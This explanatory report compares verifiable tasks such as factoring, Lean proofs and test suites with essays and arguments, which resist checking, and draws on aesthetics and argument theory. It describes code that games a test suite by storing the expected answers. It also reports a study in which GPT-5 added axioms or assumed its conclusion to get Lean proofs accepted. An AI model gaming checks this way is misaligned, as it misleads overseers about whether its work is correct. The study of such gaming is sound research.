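# Why the Quality of Arguments and Prose Has No Cheap Verification Procedure

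## What makes some work cheaper to check than to do?

A verification procedure is a fixed method that anyone can apply to a finished piece of work to decide whether it meets a stated standard. Mathematics and programming have good ones: a computer can confirm a formal proof, and a set of tests can expose most faults in a program, with a small fraction of the effort it took to produce the proof or program. Essays, policy arguments and stories have nothing comparable. Somebody competent has to read one and think about it to judge whether it is good, and two competent readers may disagree. This difference matters more now because developers train AI models by scoring their output automatically, which is far easier where a verification procedure exists. In this report, a check is *cheap* if it takes far less effort than producing the work and seldom errs, even on work designed to pass it.

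### A factoring problem, worked through

One can find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 by trial and error, dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, but the twenty-third, 83, goes in exactly 97 times, so the search takes 23 divisions. Someone given the answer "83 and 97" can confirm it with one multiplication. Confirming that 83 and 97 are themselves prime takes eight more small divisions, since it is enough to try 2, 3, 5 and 7 on each.

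The gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two secret primes, one of a series of challenge numbers meant to gauge the strength of a common encryption method. Dividing it by each prime in turn would take about 10^127 divisions. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, found the factors in September 2026 with a much better algorithm and some help from AI coding agents. The search still took the equivalent of about 4,900 days on one graphics processor, spread over many processors. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Lu estimated the cost at $414,000. John D. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, prints the number and its two 130-digit factors. Multiplying them by the school method takes 130 × 130 = 16,900 single-digit products, which would take a person a few days and a computer no noticeable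 time.

The check also works without knowing how the answer was found. In *RSA-896*, Stephen Weis (2026) gives little more than an even larger challenge number, its two factors and the remark that he found them with the AI model Claude. A reader who distrusts all of this can multiply the factors and compare the product with the challenge number.

### Certificates and the class NP

The pair of factors is a certificate, information that comes with an answer and lets anyone confirm it quickly without repeating the search. Cook lists others in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, such as certificates that a large number is prime and certificates that a solution to certain planning problems is the best possible one, so that a phone can confirm what a large computer found. Claims that *no* solution exists are usually harder to certify, because a failed search may simply have missed one.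 Some of these claims do have certificates, though. If a problem requires x + y to be at least 2 and also at most 1, pointing to those two requirements proves that it has no solution.

A short, easily checked answer can take generations to find. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial function's "Jacobian determinant" is a constant other than zero, another polynomial function reverses it. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes a counterexample, short enough to fit in one social media post, that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic found with Claude. To confirm such a counterexample, one computes the determinant to check that it is a nonzero constant, then shows that the function sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can reverse it.

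In computer science, the class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can *check* in such a time, including factoring and sudoku on grids of any size. Everything in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are the same is an open question, known as P versus NP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported on 3 December 2026 that it was still unresolved. Most researchers expect the classes to be different.

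So the belief that some problems are really harder to solve than to check rests on long experience and has not been proved. Some gaps do close. Researchers had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime belongs to NP, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it also belongs to P, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts. The theory also assumes that every problem in NP comes with a specification, a statement of what the work must do that is exact enough to test, such as "Find two smaller numbers whose product is 8,051."

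### Proof checkers

Some mathematical results offer no object that anyone could write down and inspect. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about polytopes, the many-dimensional versions of flat-sided solids such as the cube. A polytope's diameter is the largest number of edges in the shortest route along its edges between any two corners. A cube has three dimensions, six sides and a diameter of 3. The conjecture stated that the diameter never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of sides. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) recalls leading an open online collaboration that tried to settle the conjecture in 2010. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof.

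The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is an argument that counterexamples must exist, so checking the disproof means checking that argument. A small counterexample could have been checked directly. But in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Sophie Huiberts reports that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure that comes from an AI system. A polytope that large has too many corners for anyone to list.

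Lean is a programming language for this purpose. A person or an AI model first defines terms such as "polytope" and "diameter" in Lean, building on simpler definitions from a shared library, and uses them to state the theorem. They then write the proof as a series of steps, each of which follows from earlier steps by an explicit rule. A small core program accepts a step only if one of its fixed rules of logic permits it. This check requires no insight into polytopes. If the proof has a gap that a human author might cover with "clearly", the program rejects it until somebody fills the gap. Huiberts had not looked at the Hirsch disproof when she wrote about it; she believed it because it came with a Lean certificate.

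Lance Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of its results without a Lean version "could have issues", which shows how much the certificate adds. Lean cannot settle whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. If the definition of a polytope contained a mistake, Lean would accept a flawless proof of a different theorem. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic attached the same caveat to another Lean-checked proof, which the company had also run through a second, independently written checker. Someone therefore still has to read the definitions and the theorem, though not the proof.

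### Unit tests

A unit test is a short program that runs one part of another program on a chosen input and compares the result with an answer the test's author fixed in advance. For a function that sorts lists, one test might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the result is 1, 2, 3. Others might use an empty list, a list with repeated entries, or a list already in order. A collection of such tests, called a test suite, runs in seconds and can run again after every change to the code.

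Passing a test suite is weaker evidence than a Lean proof, because the suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought of, while the proof covers every case the theorem mentions. Both are quick to check because people did slow work earlier. For Lean, they designed a formal language and filled its library with definitions. For tests, they worked out which inputs matter and what the right outputs are. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, calls this front-loading and gives the simplest case, a competition mathematics problem that anyone can mark with the answer key. Proofs also require more work from the producer, since somebody has to turn the argument into Lean. Anthropic's Claude spent 11 days doing that for Fermat's Last Theorem, according to NDTV, even though mathematicians already had a proof.

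### Wei's groups and conditions

Wei sorts tasks by comparing the cost of checking with the cost of doing.

- **Easier to check:** sudoku, or a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build and which any visitor can try out.
- **About equal:** adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum means doing it again, and some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own.
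- **Harder to check:** the diet advice "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a moment to propose and years to test. Wei puts the fact-checking of an essay here as well.

Wei is interested in the comparison because of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times, which is too much work for a person to score, so the scoring must be automatic. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for this method, and formal proofs and tested programs meet them to different degrees.

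| Condition | Proof in Lean | Program with a test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once people accept the formal statement | As far as the tests capture the task |
| Checking one solution takes seconds | For short proofs; very long ones need more | Usually |
| Many solutions can go through at once | Yes | Yes |
| The verdict tracks real quality closely | Very closely, as regards correctness | Depends on how much the tests cover |
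| Solutions can be ranked, not only passed or failed | No | Partly, by the share of tests passed |

Factoring a 2048-bit number shows why the last row matters more than it may seem to. The task meets the other four conditions, yet by Cook's estimate factoring a number of this size, the minimum he gives for secure use today, would take some ten billion times the effort of RSA-260. Nobody can tell from a wrong guess at a factor how close it was, so training cannot build on it. Wei's example of a task that meets all five conditions is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. Every arrangement that works can be scored by the size of the outer hexagon, and smaller is better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions and keeps improving the best, suits problems like this. Wei notes that when a task has only right and wrong answers, averaging over many problems can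 give a graded score.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from these conditions. It holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and AI has solved them. This fairly supports the claim about verifiable tasks but is much weaker evidence about tasks that are hard to verify. As Wei also observes, a benchmark without a quick and agreed check would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few cases that could have contradicted the law.

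### Three claims about easy checking

"Easy to check" can mean that checking the work takes less effort than doing it, that checking takes little effort overall, or that the check is reliable even against work made to pass it. People often treat these as the same, but a task can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

A computer can add two 900-digit numbers almost instantly. Checking the sum is also fast, but it saves no work compared with doing the addition. Checking a long mathematical paper line by line may take a referee months, but that is far less time than the author spent on it. Lean lets a machine do part of the referee's work, but only the part that concerns correctness. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second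 without sleep. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who trusts the computer's verdict but says he does not yet understand the proof.

A check can be fast and still be unreliable. If whoever writes the sorting function can see the test suite, the function could simply store the expected answer for each test input. It would then pass every test without being able to sort anything. The suite would still run quickly and catch most honest mistakes. It fails only against a program that a person or a training process has shaped to fit it. A quick look at Wei's website has the same weakness. A visitor can see within minutes whether the pictures load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

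Factoring has no such gap, since any two numbers that multiply to the target are a correct answer. Lean comes close. A cheat would have to misstate the theorem or slip in an extra assumption, and Lean can list every assumption a proof depends on, so a suspicious reader knows where to look. People dispute whether intellectual work in general is easier to check than to produce. Even if it is, a check used in training also needs to be reliable, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores highly.

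For work that has neither a formal statement nor a test suite, developers commonly use a judge model, a language model that they instruct to score a text or to pick the better of two. They often give it a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A rubric for a policy memo might allot four points for answering the question, three for evidence and three for clarity. The judge model awards points for each criterion, and a program adds them up to produce the reward. This takes seconds and, unlike Lean or a test suite, works for a text on any subject. But each award is the judge model's estimate, and checking those estimates requires something to compare them with.

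## What could an essay or an argument be checked against?

Ground truth is an answer, known independently of the judge, against which someone can compare a verdict. In factoring, the original number is the ground truth. A rubric score for an essay usually has no ground truth to compare it with. There may be no fact beyond how readers respond, the fact may be unavailable when the essay needs judging, or nobody may have settled what the essay is for.

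### Readers' responses

Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, discusses how to check a language model's answers but leaves out questions of beauty, such as whether a plain or an ornate poem about the same storm is more beautiful, because these judgements rest largely on social norms and personal feeling. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), held that many literary disputes have a right answer, but he made an exception for differences of age and temperament. A reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and on Hume's view none of these preferences is a mistake.

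A survey could show which of the storm poems more people prefer, but the result would describe only the respondents' preferences, and different respondents might prefer the other poem.

### Answers out of reach

"Fusion will supply most of the world's electricity by 2070" is either true or false, but someone grading an essay that defends it today cannot find out which. A philosophical thesis such as "Nobody has free will" is even harder to check, because even if it is also true or false, there is no date by which a grader could find out.

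In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls work on such questions *conceptual research*. People have to evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing, rather than by experiment, observation or formal methods such as proof, and they never get to see the answer afterwards. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. A conceptual question is then one with no accessible ground truth and no agreed method of settling it, on which people can still make progress by arguing.

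The definition depends on how people can evaluate the work, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it does not count as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. The category also depends on when the work is judged, because an experiment that becomes possible in ten years can't help someone who must evaluate the work today. Carlsmith notes that early discussions of whether AI systems might deceive their developers were purely theoretical, and that researchers can now test some of the ideas on real models.

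Carlsmith also points out that philosophers often agree about which papers are good even when they disagree about the answers. They can recognise a new argument or a forceful objection. These judgements are evidence of skill in arguing, but a skilful argument can support a false thesis. Carlsmith regards humanity's record of evaluating conceptual work as weak compared with its record in the sciences, because disagreements in conceptual fields are so widespread and last so long.

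### Unstated purposes

Nobody can say whether an essay is good without knowing whom it is for. If an essay argues for closing a town's high street to cars, councillors who vote next week need the costs and the likely effect on traffic, newspaper readers may first need a reason to care, and a teacher marking it as a student's work wants to see command of the evidence. The same essay could serve any one of these readers well and fail the others. Hume thought a critic should judge each work by how well it fits its purpose, which for oratory is to persuade, for history to instruct, and for poetry to please. Arguments alone have several purposes. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017), a survey of theories of what makes an argument good, lists persuading an audience, resolving a dispute, reaching agreement, completing an inquiry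 and recommending an action.

Readers may not be able to tell a text's purpose from the text itself. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that the Irish poor sell their children as food, is monstrous as a policy paper but a classic as satire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009) describes a similar case about painting, invented by the philosopher Kendall Walton. He imagined a kind of artwork called a "guernica", with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* but a surface that sticks out from the wall like a relief map. To people who took Picasso's flat canvas for one of these, it might look cold and lifeless instead of violent. Walton believed that it is correct to classify the work as a painting because Picasso meant it as one and his society had paintings, but nobody could learn those facts by looking harder at the canvas.

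A missing purpose also explains why the theory of P and NP, which deals only with exactly specified problems, does not apply to essays. In an online discussion about checking and producing, one commenter compared choosing a refrigerator with an exactly specified problem, counting the ways to make a logical formula true. For instance, "A or B" is true in three of the four possible cases. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 cases, and researchers generally believe that no quick check exists for a claimed count. Still, a method that would work given enough time is easy to describe, since it only involves trying every case and counting those that make the formula true.

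Nobody can describe a method, however slow, for answering "Which refrigerator is best for me, by my own long-term values?", because nobody has written down what to compute. If someone could write a function that took a refrigerator's details and quickly returned a score, a computer could score every model on sale and pick the highest. Writing could still be hard with an equivalent function for essays, because there are far too many possible essays to score them all. Finding an essay above a given score would then be a problem in NP, meaning that a solution would be quick to check but perhaps hard to find. Without such a function, the task is not defined precisely enough to be a problem in complexity theory, so a proof that P and NP differ would not show that essays are easier to judge than to write.

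### Wei's conditions applied to an essay

Suppose somebody wants to train a model on the 3,000-word essay about the high street and many others like it. Wei's first condition for this is that everyone agrees what a good solution is. Readers would agree to reject an essay that contradicted itself or was about the wrong town. They would agree less when comparing two competent essays, and these are the comparisons that matter as writers improve.

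The next condition is speed. Wei asks for a check that takes a few seconds, but the essay takes 12 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and looking up its facts takes longer. Wei cites "Brandolini's law", the adage that refuting nonsense takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. The condition after that is scale, meaning that many essays can be checked at once. A thousand such essays would take 200 hours to read, though a thousand readers could share the work. A judge model is fast enough to meet both conditions, but its speed doesn't show that its scores are right.

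The lack of ground truth matters most for Wei's fourth condition, that the verdict closely tracks real quality. When a test suite passes a faulty program, the programmer can discover the fault later and count it as the suite's error. A reader's score for an essay can usually be compared only with other readers' scores. These do not show who is wrong when two readers disagree, and readers who agree may share a prejudice. It is therefore hard to measure whether essay scores meet this condition, let alone make them meet it.

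Essays meet the last condition, that judges can rank solutions, better than factoring does. Readers can often tell that a second draft is better than the first, but ranking essays by different writers is harder. If one essay has better evidence and the other is clearer, their ranking depends on how much each quality matters to the intended readers.

### Criteria inside criteria

An essay could be checked against written criteria. Most teachers would accept "The essay is well organised" as a criterion, but two teachers could apply it differently, so it seems to need breaking into parts.

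| Narrower criterion | What the judge must still decide |
|---|---|
| The essay has section headings | Nothing |
| The main claim comes in the first paragraph | Which claim is the main one |
| Each paragraph makes one point | What counts as one point |
| The points come in a sensible order | What is sensible |
| No part is longer than it deserves | What each part deserves |

Only the headings can be checked without judgement. Finding the main claim and counting points take some interpretation, though a competent reader will seldom struggle. "Sensible" and "deserves" are openly evaluative, and they account for most of what "well organised" meant. Someone could break "a sensible order" down further, into "Explain each term before using it" and "Answer the strongest objection before concluding". The first rule is fairly plain, but the second still requires the judge to decide which objection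 is strongest.

A rubric's author can stop this regress at any point by settling for a plain rule, such as "State the main claim within the first 100 words". Such a rule is easy to check because it no longer requires judging whether the essay is well organised. A muddled essay can therefore satisfy it, and a good essay can break it, for instance by leading sceptical shopkeepers gradually to a conclusion they would have rejected at the start.

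Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance, simplicity and spirit in writing, but that when critics discuss particular works, they turn out to mean different things by those words. In science, he thought, people more often disagree about the general claims than about particular cases, and explaining the terms commonly ends the dispute. If he was right, a whole committee's approval of a rubric is weak evidence that its members would give the same essay the same score.

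Specialists have the same difficulty. Wachsmuth and colleagues drew on theories from Aristotle onwards to build a taxonomy of 15 dimensions of argument quality. Overall quality is at the top. Beneath it are cogency (is the reasoning good?), effectiveness (does it persuade?) and reasonableness (does it help to resolve the issue?), which divide into 11 narrower dimensions. One of the 11 is arrangement, which an argument has if it presents its parts "in the right order".

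Their definition of relevance is less openly evaluative, but applying it still requires a judgment about what counts as a good reason. A premise is relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion. Flattery may contribute to an audience's accepting a conclusion, yet it is not a relevant premise. To exclude it, the judge has to read "contributes" as "gives a good reason". The definition of sufficiency is explicitly evaluative, since the premises must give "enough support to make it rational to draw" the conclusion.

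The paper gives the example of an argument that execution is wrong because it violates an inalienable right to life that everyone has, murderers included. If the premise is true, it strongly supports the conclusion. A reader who believes that murderers forfeit this right will dispute the premise instead, and the disagreement is then about another dimension, acceptability. A premise is acceptable if it is "rationally worthy of being believed".

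An argument can also be judged by how it deals with objections. Some theorists required a good argument to answer every objection, but the number of possible objections may be infinite. Wachsmuth and colleagues therefore required only that an argument adequately rebut the objections its author could anticipate. This standard can be met, but the judge must decide which objections the author should have foreseen and what counts as an adequate rebuttal.

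Unlike the other criteria, effectiveness has a ground truth once somebody has named the target audience. An argument is effective if it persuades that audience, and a researcher can measure this by asking people's opinions before and after they read it. But effectiveness is a poor substitute for the other criteria, since bad arguments can persuade. The survey quotes an older question about whether a "strong" argument is one that wins the audience over, which experiments can measure, or one that ought to win them over.

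### Sibley's argument

A sufficiently long and detailed list of criteria might do better. This hope dates back at least to 1715, when the French writer Jean Terrasson held that critics should approach a literary problem as Descartes had approached physics. Jean-Baptiste Dubos disagreed four years later, pointing out that people judge a stew by tasting it, not by working out the proportions of its ingredients.

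Frank Sibley (1959) developed this remark into an argument in *Aesthetic Concepts*. Anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can point out that a novel has many characters or that a poem rhymes regularly. Other descriptions require what Sibley calls taste, an ability to notice things, not a personal liking. They use aesthetic terms such as "unified", "balanced", "delicate", "moving" and "trite". A work has these qualities because of its plain features, but Sibley argues that no list of plain features, however long, guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.

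He compares "delicate" with "intelligent". There is no fixed list of things an intelligent person must be able to do, but being good at chess can only count in favour of someone's intelligence, and after enough such evidence nobody could sensibly deny it. "Delicate" works differently, because pale colours, slim shapes and gentle curves are as typical of insipid things as of delicate ones. Similarly, regular metre and rhyme give one poem its power and make another monotonous. More precise words would not help, because the exact shade that makes one picture delicate can spoil the next.

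Sibley allows a few odd cases in which a description is enough to show that an aesthetic term applies, such as a detailed account of a hideous face. He also admits that plain features can rule a term out. A painting that consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey cannot be garish. So even if a plain check can never certify good work, it may be able to reject some bad work.

Sibley's case rests on examples and on the intuition that someone who has heard a full description of an unseen picture can still wonder whether it is delicate. This is not a proof, and it doesn't rule out prediction. Sibley describes a person without taste who studies many examples, works out some rules and often says the right thing. But this person can't be sure about the next case, because a slight change in the object could make the rules fail without warning.

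Sibley's argument applies more directly to stories than to policy essays. "The evidence is sufficient" seems closer to "intelligent" than to "delicate", since good evidence normally counts only in favour of that verdict. But Sibley did not think "intelligent" could be applied mechanically either, because each new case may combine the relevant features in a new way, and somebody has to weigh them. On his account, a checklist can't replace the judgement needed to assess a policy essay or the taste needed to assess a story.

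### Beardsley's general criteria

Sibley's argument covers only qualities such as unity and delicacy. Sibley (2001), in *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic*, treats verdicts, meaning judgements that a work is good or bad, as a separate matter. The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley thought that there were general criteria for verdicts. In his theory a work is valuable so far as it can give people an aesthetic experience, which unity, complexity and intensity produce, according to *Relevance and Generality in Aesthetic Evaluation* (1989), a dissertation on his work. A critic who praises a story for its unity is therefore giving a reason that would count in favour of any story. The theory can also account for Sibley's two poems, since regular metre helps one by making it more unified and harms the other by making it less intense.

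If Beardsley is right, a judge at least knows what to look for, and a rubric with those three headings would be better than an arbitrary one. It would not be a verification procedure, because the three can conflict, as when every qualification added to an essay makes it more complex and less unified, and somebody has to decide on the best balance. More importantly, "unified" is the first word on Sibley's list of aesthetic terms. Beardsley supplies a step from unity to merit, but a mechanical check would also need a rule leading from plain features to unity. Sibley denies that there is such a rule, and he and Beardsley can both be correct.

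Beardsley classed some qualities of this sort as plain description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Beardsley's Aesthetics* gives two of his examples, that a painting has a small red patch in one corner and that a Haydn symphony "abounds in dynamic tension". He held that, in principle, anyone with normal eyes and ears can confirm either if they are sensitive, attentive and experienced enough. That condition hardly matters for the red patch, but for the symphony it includes everything Sibley meant by taste. In a 1946 essay, Beardsley and William Wimsatt compared judging a poem to judging a pudding or a machine, because we demand that each work. We can check a washing machine by seeing whether the clothes come out clean, but the only way to check a pudding is to taste it, as Dubos recommended for stew.

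The choice of criteria is also open to dispute. The 1989 dissertation accepts Beardsley's basic idea but argues that other features produce aesthetic experience too. *The Myth of the Aesthetic* objects that Sibley's list reflects what critics happened to value in the mid-twentieth century. It cites the philosopher Berys Gaut, who observes that a modern list would include being transgressive and resisting closure. Readers may admire a story that resists closure partly because it is less unified. Beardsley could answer that greater complexity or intensity makes up for the lost unity, but if he can always give that answer, it is hard to see what could count against his theory.

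### Hume's good judges

Hume accepted that critics need rules, but his final standard was the "joint verdict" of critics who have good sense and a delicate taste, have practised, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. To explain delicacy he borrowed a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

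The key in the cask serves as ground truth, which Hume saw is usually missing. He wrote that the two men would have had just as fine a palate if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to prove. A critic can be right about an essay and still have no way to convince a doubter. Hume thought the nearest thing to the key was an accepted principle of good writing, drawn from admired works, that the critic could show the doubter applied to the case at hand. Even in the story, the key confirms only that the men were right about the leather and the iron, not that they were right to call the wine good.

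Hume's standard also requires a way to tell good critics from pretenders. He called the question of how to do this embarrassing, and answered that whether someone is a good critic is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence like any other. This helps somewhat, because it is easier to investigate a few critics than every text they might read. But "good sense" and "delicate taste" are themselves evaluative terms, and the best test of delicacy Hume could offer was how a critic responds to works that many nations and ages have admired.

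The test of time is slow. Hume's model case is Homer, who was admired in Athens and Rome and was still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later. The test is also less final than Hume supposed. He thought that ranking John Ogilby with Milton, or John Bunyan with Joseph Addison, was as absurd as calling a molehill as high as Tenerife. Later readers have agreed with him about Ogilby, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic, and many critics would put it above anything by Addison.

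## Why can an argument not be checked line by line like a proof?

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are all true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. "Every English town has a castle, and Swindon is an English town, so Swindon has a castle" is valid but unsound, because many English towns, including Swindon, have no castle. A proof checker such as Lean confirms validity. Mathematicians seldom need to worry about whether their premises are true, because they start from agreed axioms and theorems already derived from them. The premises of an essay are mostly claims about the world or about what matters, and readers have to judge those for themselves. Readers must often also work out what the argument is before they can check its validity.

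### Differences between arguments and proofs

Suppose the essay about the high street contains the sentence "Traffic makes shopping there unpleasant, so the council should close the street to cars." The conclusion follows only if closing the street would make shopping pleasanter, the council has the power to do it and the drawbacks would be bearable. Most writers leave such premises out, because an essay that stated them all would be unreadable. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rebuild 3,175 arguments as explicit lists of premises. The arguments came from debating handbooks, a newspaper's debate column and similar sources, and AI models wrote more than half of them. The average argument needed about eight premises, of which about 41% were missing from the original text. That figure depends on which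 premises the model included, but a reader who checked only the sentences on the page would clearly miss many of them.

A word can also change its meaning partway through an argument. "The council will close the high street. Shops on a closed street cannot trade. So the shops will be unable to trade." Each premise is true on its most natural reading, but the first is about closing the street to cars and the second is about a street closed to everybody. Checking the sentences one at a time will not find the mistake, because each premise is true under its own meaning of "closed". In Lean, the writer would have to define "closed" once, and one of the premises would then be plainly false.

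Many good arguments are not deductively valid, even with every premise stated. If trade rose in eight of ten similar towns after they closed their high streets to cars, we can reasonably expect a rise in this town too. A reader who then learns that most of this town's shoppers drive in from villages without buses should be less confident, even though the evidence from the ten towns is still true. Logicians call such reasoning *defeasible*. A reader can check a proof without considering anything outside it, because no added premise can make a valid argument invalid. Judging a defeasible argument also requires considering what else might be relevant.

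Policy arguments also involve weighing considerations against each other. Closing the street would make it safer for children and harder to reach for people who cannot walk far. Both claims are true and relevant, and no rule of logic determines how much each should count. The writer could make the argument valid by adding the premise "The gain in safety outweighs the loss of access", but the councillors disagree about exactly that premise.

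### Translating arguments into logic

One can make any argument valid by adding the premise "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." Ryu and colleagues point out that earlier work in informal logic showed this even for arguments from evidence. A logic checker will accept the result, but it does not test the added premise, and any doubts about the step from evidence to conclusion now apply to that premise.

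Ryu and colleagues automated the whole translation. A language model lists an argument's premises, including the unstated ones, and turns the list into formulas. A program tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The language model then translates the formulas back into English, and a judge model assesses whether this version represents the original argument accurately, without omitting anything essential or including anything unnecessary. If a test fails, the system tries again with feedback.

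In the team's evaluation, every reconstruction was valid, both from the new system and from an earlier one designed for criticisms in peer reviews (*ReviewScore*, 2025). But when a judge model compared the two systems' reconstructions, it rated the new system's as more faithful in almost four-fifths of the cases that were not ties. The validity scores did not reflect this difference. The comparison is imperfect, since people who checked a sample of the judge's choices found 89.5% of them correct. Unlike validity, which can be tested exactly and with little effort here, faithfulness requires a judgement about what the author meant.

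A model that writes both the translation and the proof could exploit this weakness. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested two 2025 models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, for this behaviour on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and asks whether a conclusion follows from them, contradicts them or does neither. When the models wrote the translation and proof together, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of their output, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. When the models could not find a proof, they usually reported failure.

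In another version of the experiment, a model had to settle on its translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 then added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it simply assumed the conclusion. Comparing the code from before and after the proof stage exposes this kind of cheating. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed its translations, but some were wrong from the start, and a judge model did not detect the errors. In a problem from the main experiment, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Lean cannot catch this error because it does not check what a relation's name means, and the judge model missed it too. Unlike an ordinary essay, these problems state most of their premises and come with an answer key.

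A translator can also correct mistakes that it should preserve. According to *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how well models translate mathematical reasoning, an invalid step in English should become an invalid step in Lean. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) cites recent work on whether models silently repair such steps instead. If they do, Lean accepts an argument that the author never made. The common tests of a translation offer limited protection. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) lists three for mathematical statements: whether the formal version compiles, whether it matches a reference translation and whether it has a proof. A wrong translation can compile and have a proof, and a reference translation exists only if somebody has already translated the statement correctly.

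Formalising an argument can still be useful, because it shows people exactly what they disagree about. *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) contains Lean code for the logician Kurt Gödel's argument that God exists. It has separate files for Gödel's 1970 manuscript and Dana Scott's variant, and for different systems of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Lean can confirm what follows from each set of premises in each system, but philosophers still have to decide which system is right and whether to accept Gödel's premise that existing necessarily is a "positive" property. Practice at reconstructing arguments also seems to help models, since those that Ryu and colleagues trained on it did better on seven critical-thinking tasks than models without this training.

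### Ten premises at 95%

Suppose a translation is faithful, the argument is valid, and each of its ten premises is 95% likely to be true. A reader checking it line by line will find little to object to. But if the premises are independent, meaning that the truth of some has no bearing on the truth of the others, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

Premises are seldom independent. If ten premises each have a 95% chance of being true and nobody knows how they are related, the probability that all ten are true could be anything from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if the premises are all true or all false together, as they might be if they all rested on the same traffic survey. It is 50% if no two can be false at once, because the ten 5% chances of error then add up. The result also depends heavily on the original estimates for each premise.

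| Probability of each premise | All ten true, if independent | All ten true, if the dependence is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 90% to 99% |
| 95% | 60% | 50% to 95% |
| 90% | 35% | 0% to 90% |

Few readers could say with any confidence whether a premise about future shopping habits is 90% or 95% likely. But if an argument depends on ten such independent premises, the chance that all of them are true is about 35% when each is 90% likely and about 60% when each is 95% likely. In a proof, each correct step is certain given the ones before it, so adding more correct steps doesn't make the conclusion less certain.

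These are the probabilities that the argument is sound. Its conclusion may be true even if a premise is false, because there may be other reasons for it. If the conclusion has an even chance of being true when at least one premise is false, its overall probability in the 60% case is 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%. A reader who finds a false premise therefore still has to judge how much the conclusion depends on it.

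### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, include *centrality* among the scores in a system for judging philosophical and similar arguments. Centrality is how much a position would be weakened if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X lowers this to 50%, a loss of one third, so an attack on X alone has a centrality of about a third.

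The project rests on the thesis that on conceptual questions, people can evaluate arguments more easily and with less dispute than conclusions. This should be easiest when they see an argument in context and, in some cases, when they score one aspect at a time. For example, utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being, and one objection is that it breaks down when amounts of well-being are infinite. People can judge this objection sensible in general, but almost irrelevant if someone defending utilitarianism was discussing only finite cases, even though nobody can settle whether utilitarianism is the correct moral theory.

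Like Carlsmith, Cooper and colleagues point out that opponents in philosophy often agree on which arguments are important. They also hold that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions, but their only support for this is that people commonly try to reach conclusions that way. A reader could judge every argument about utilitarianism correctly and still not know how to weigh them together.

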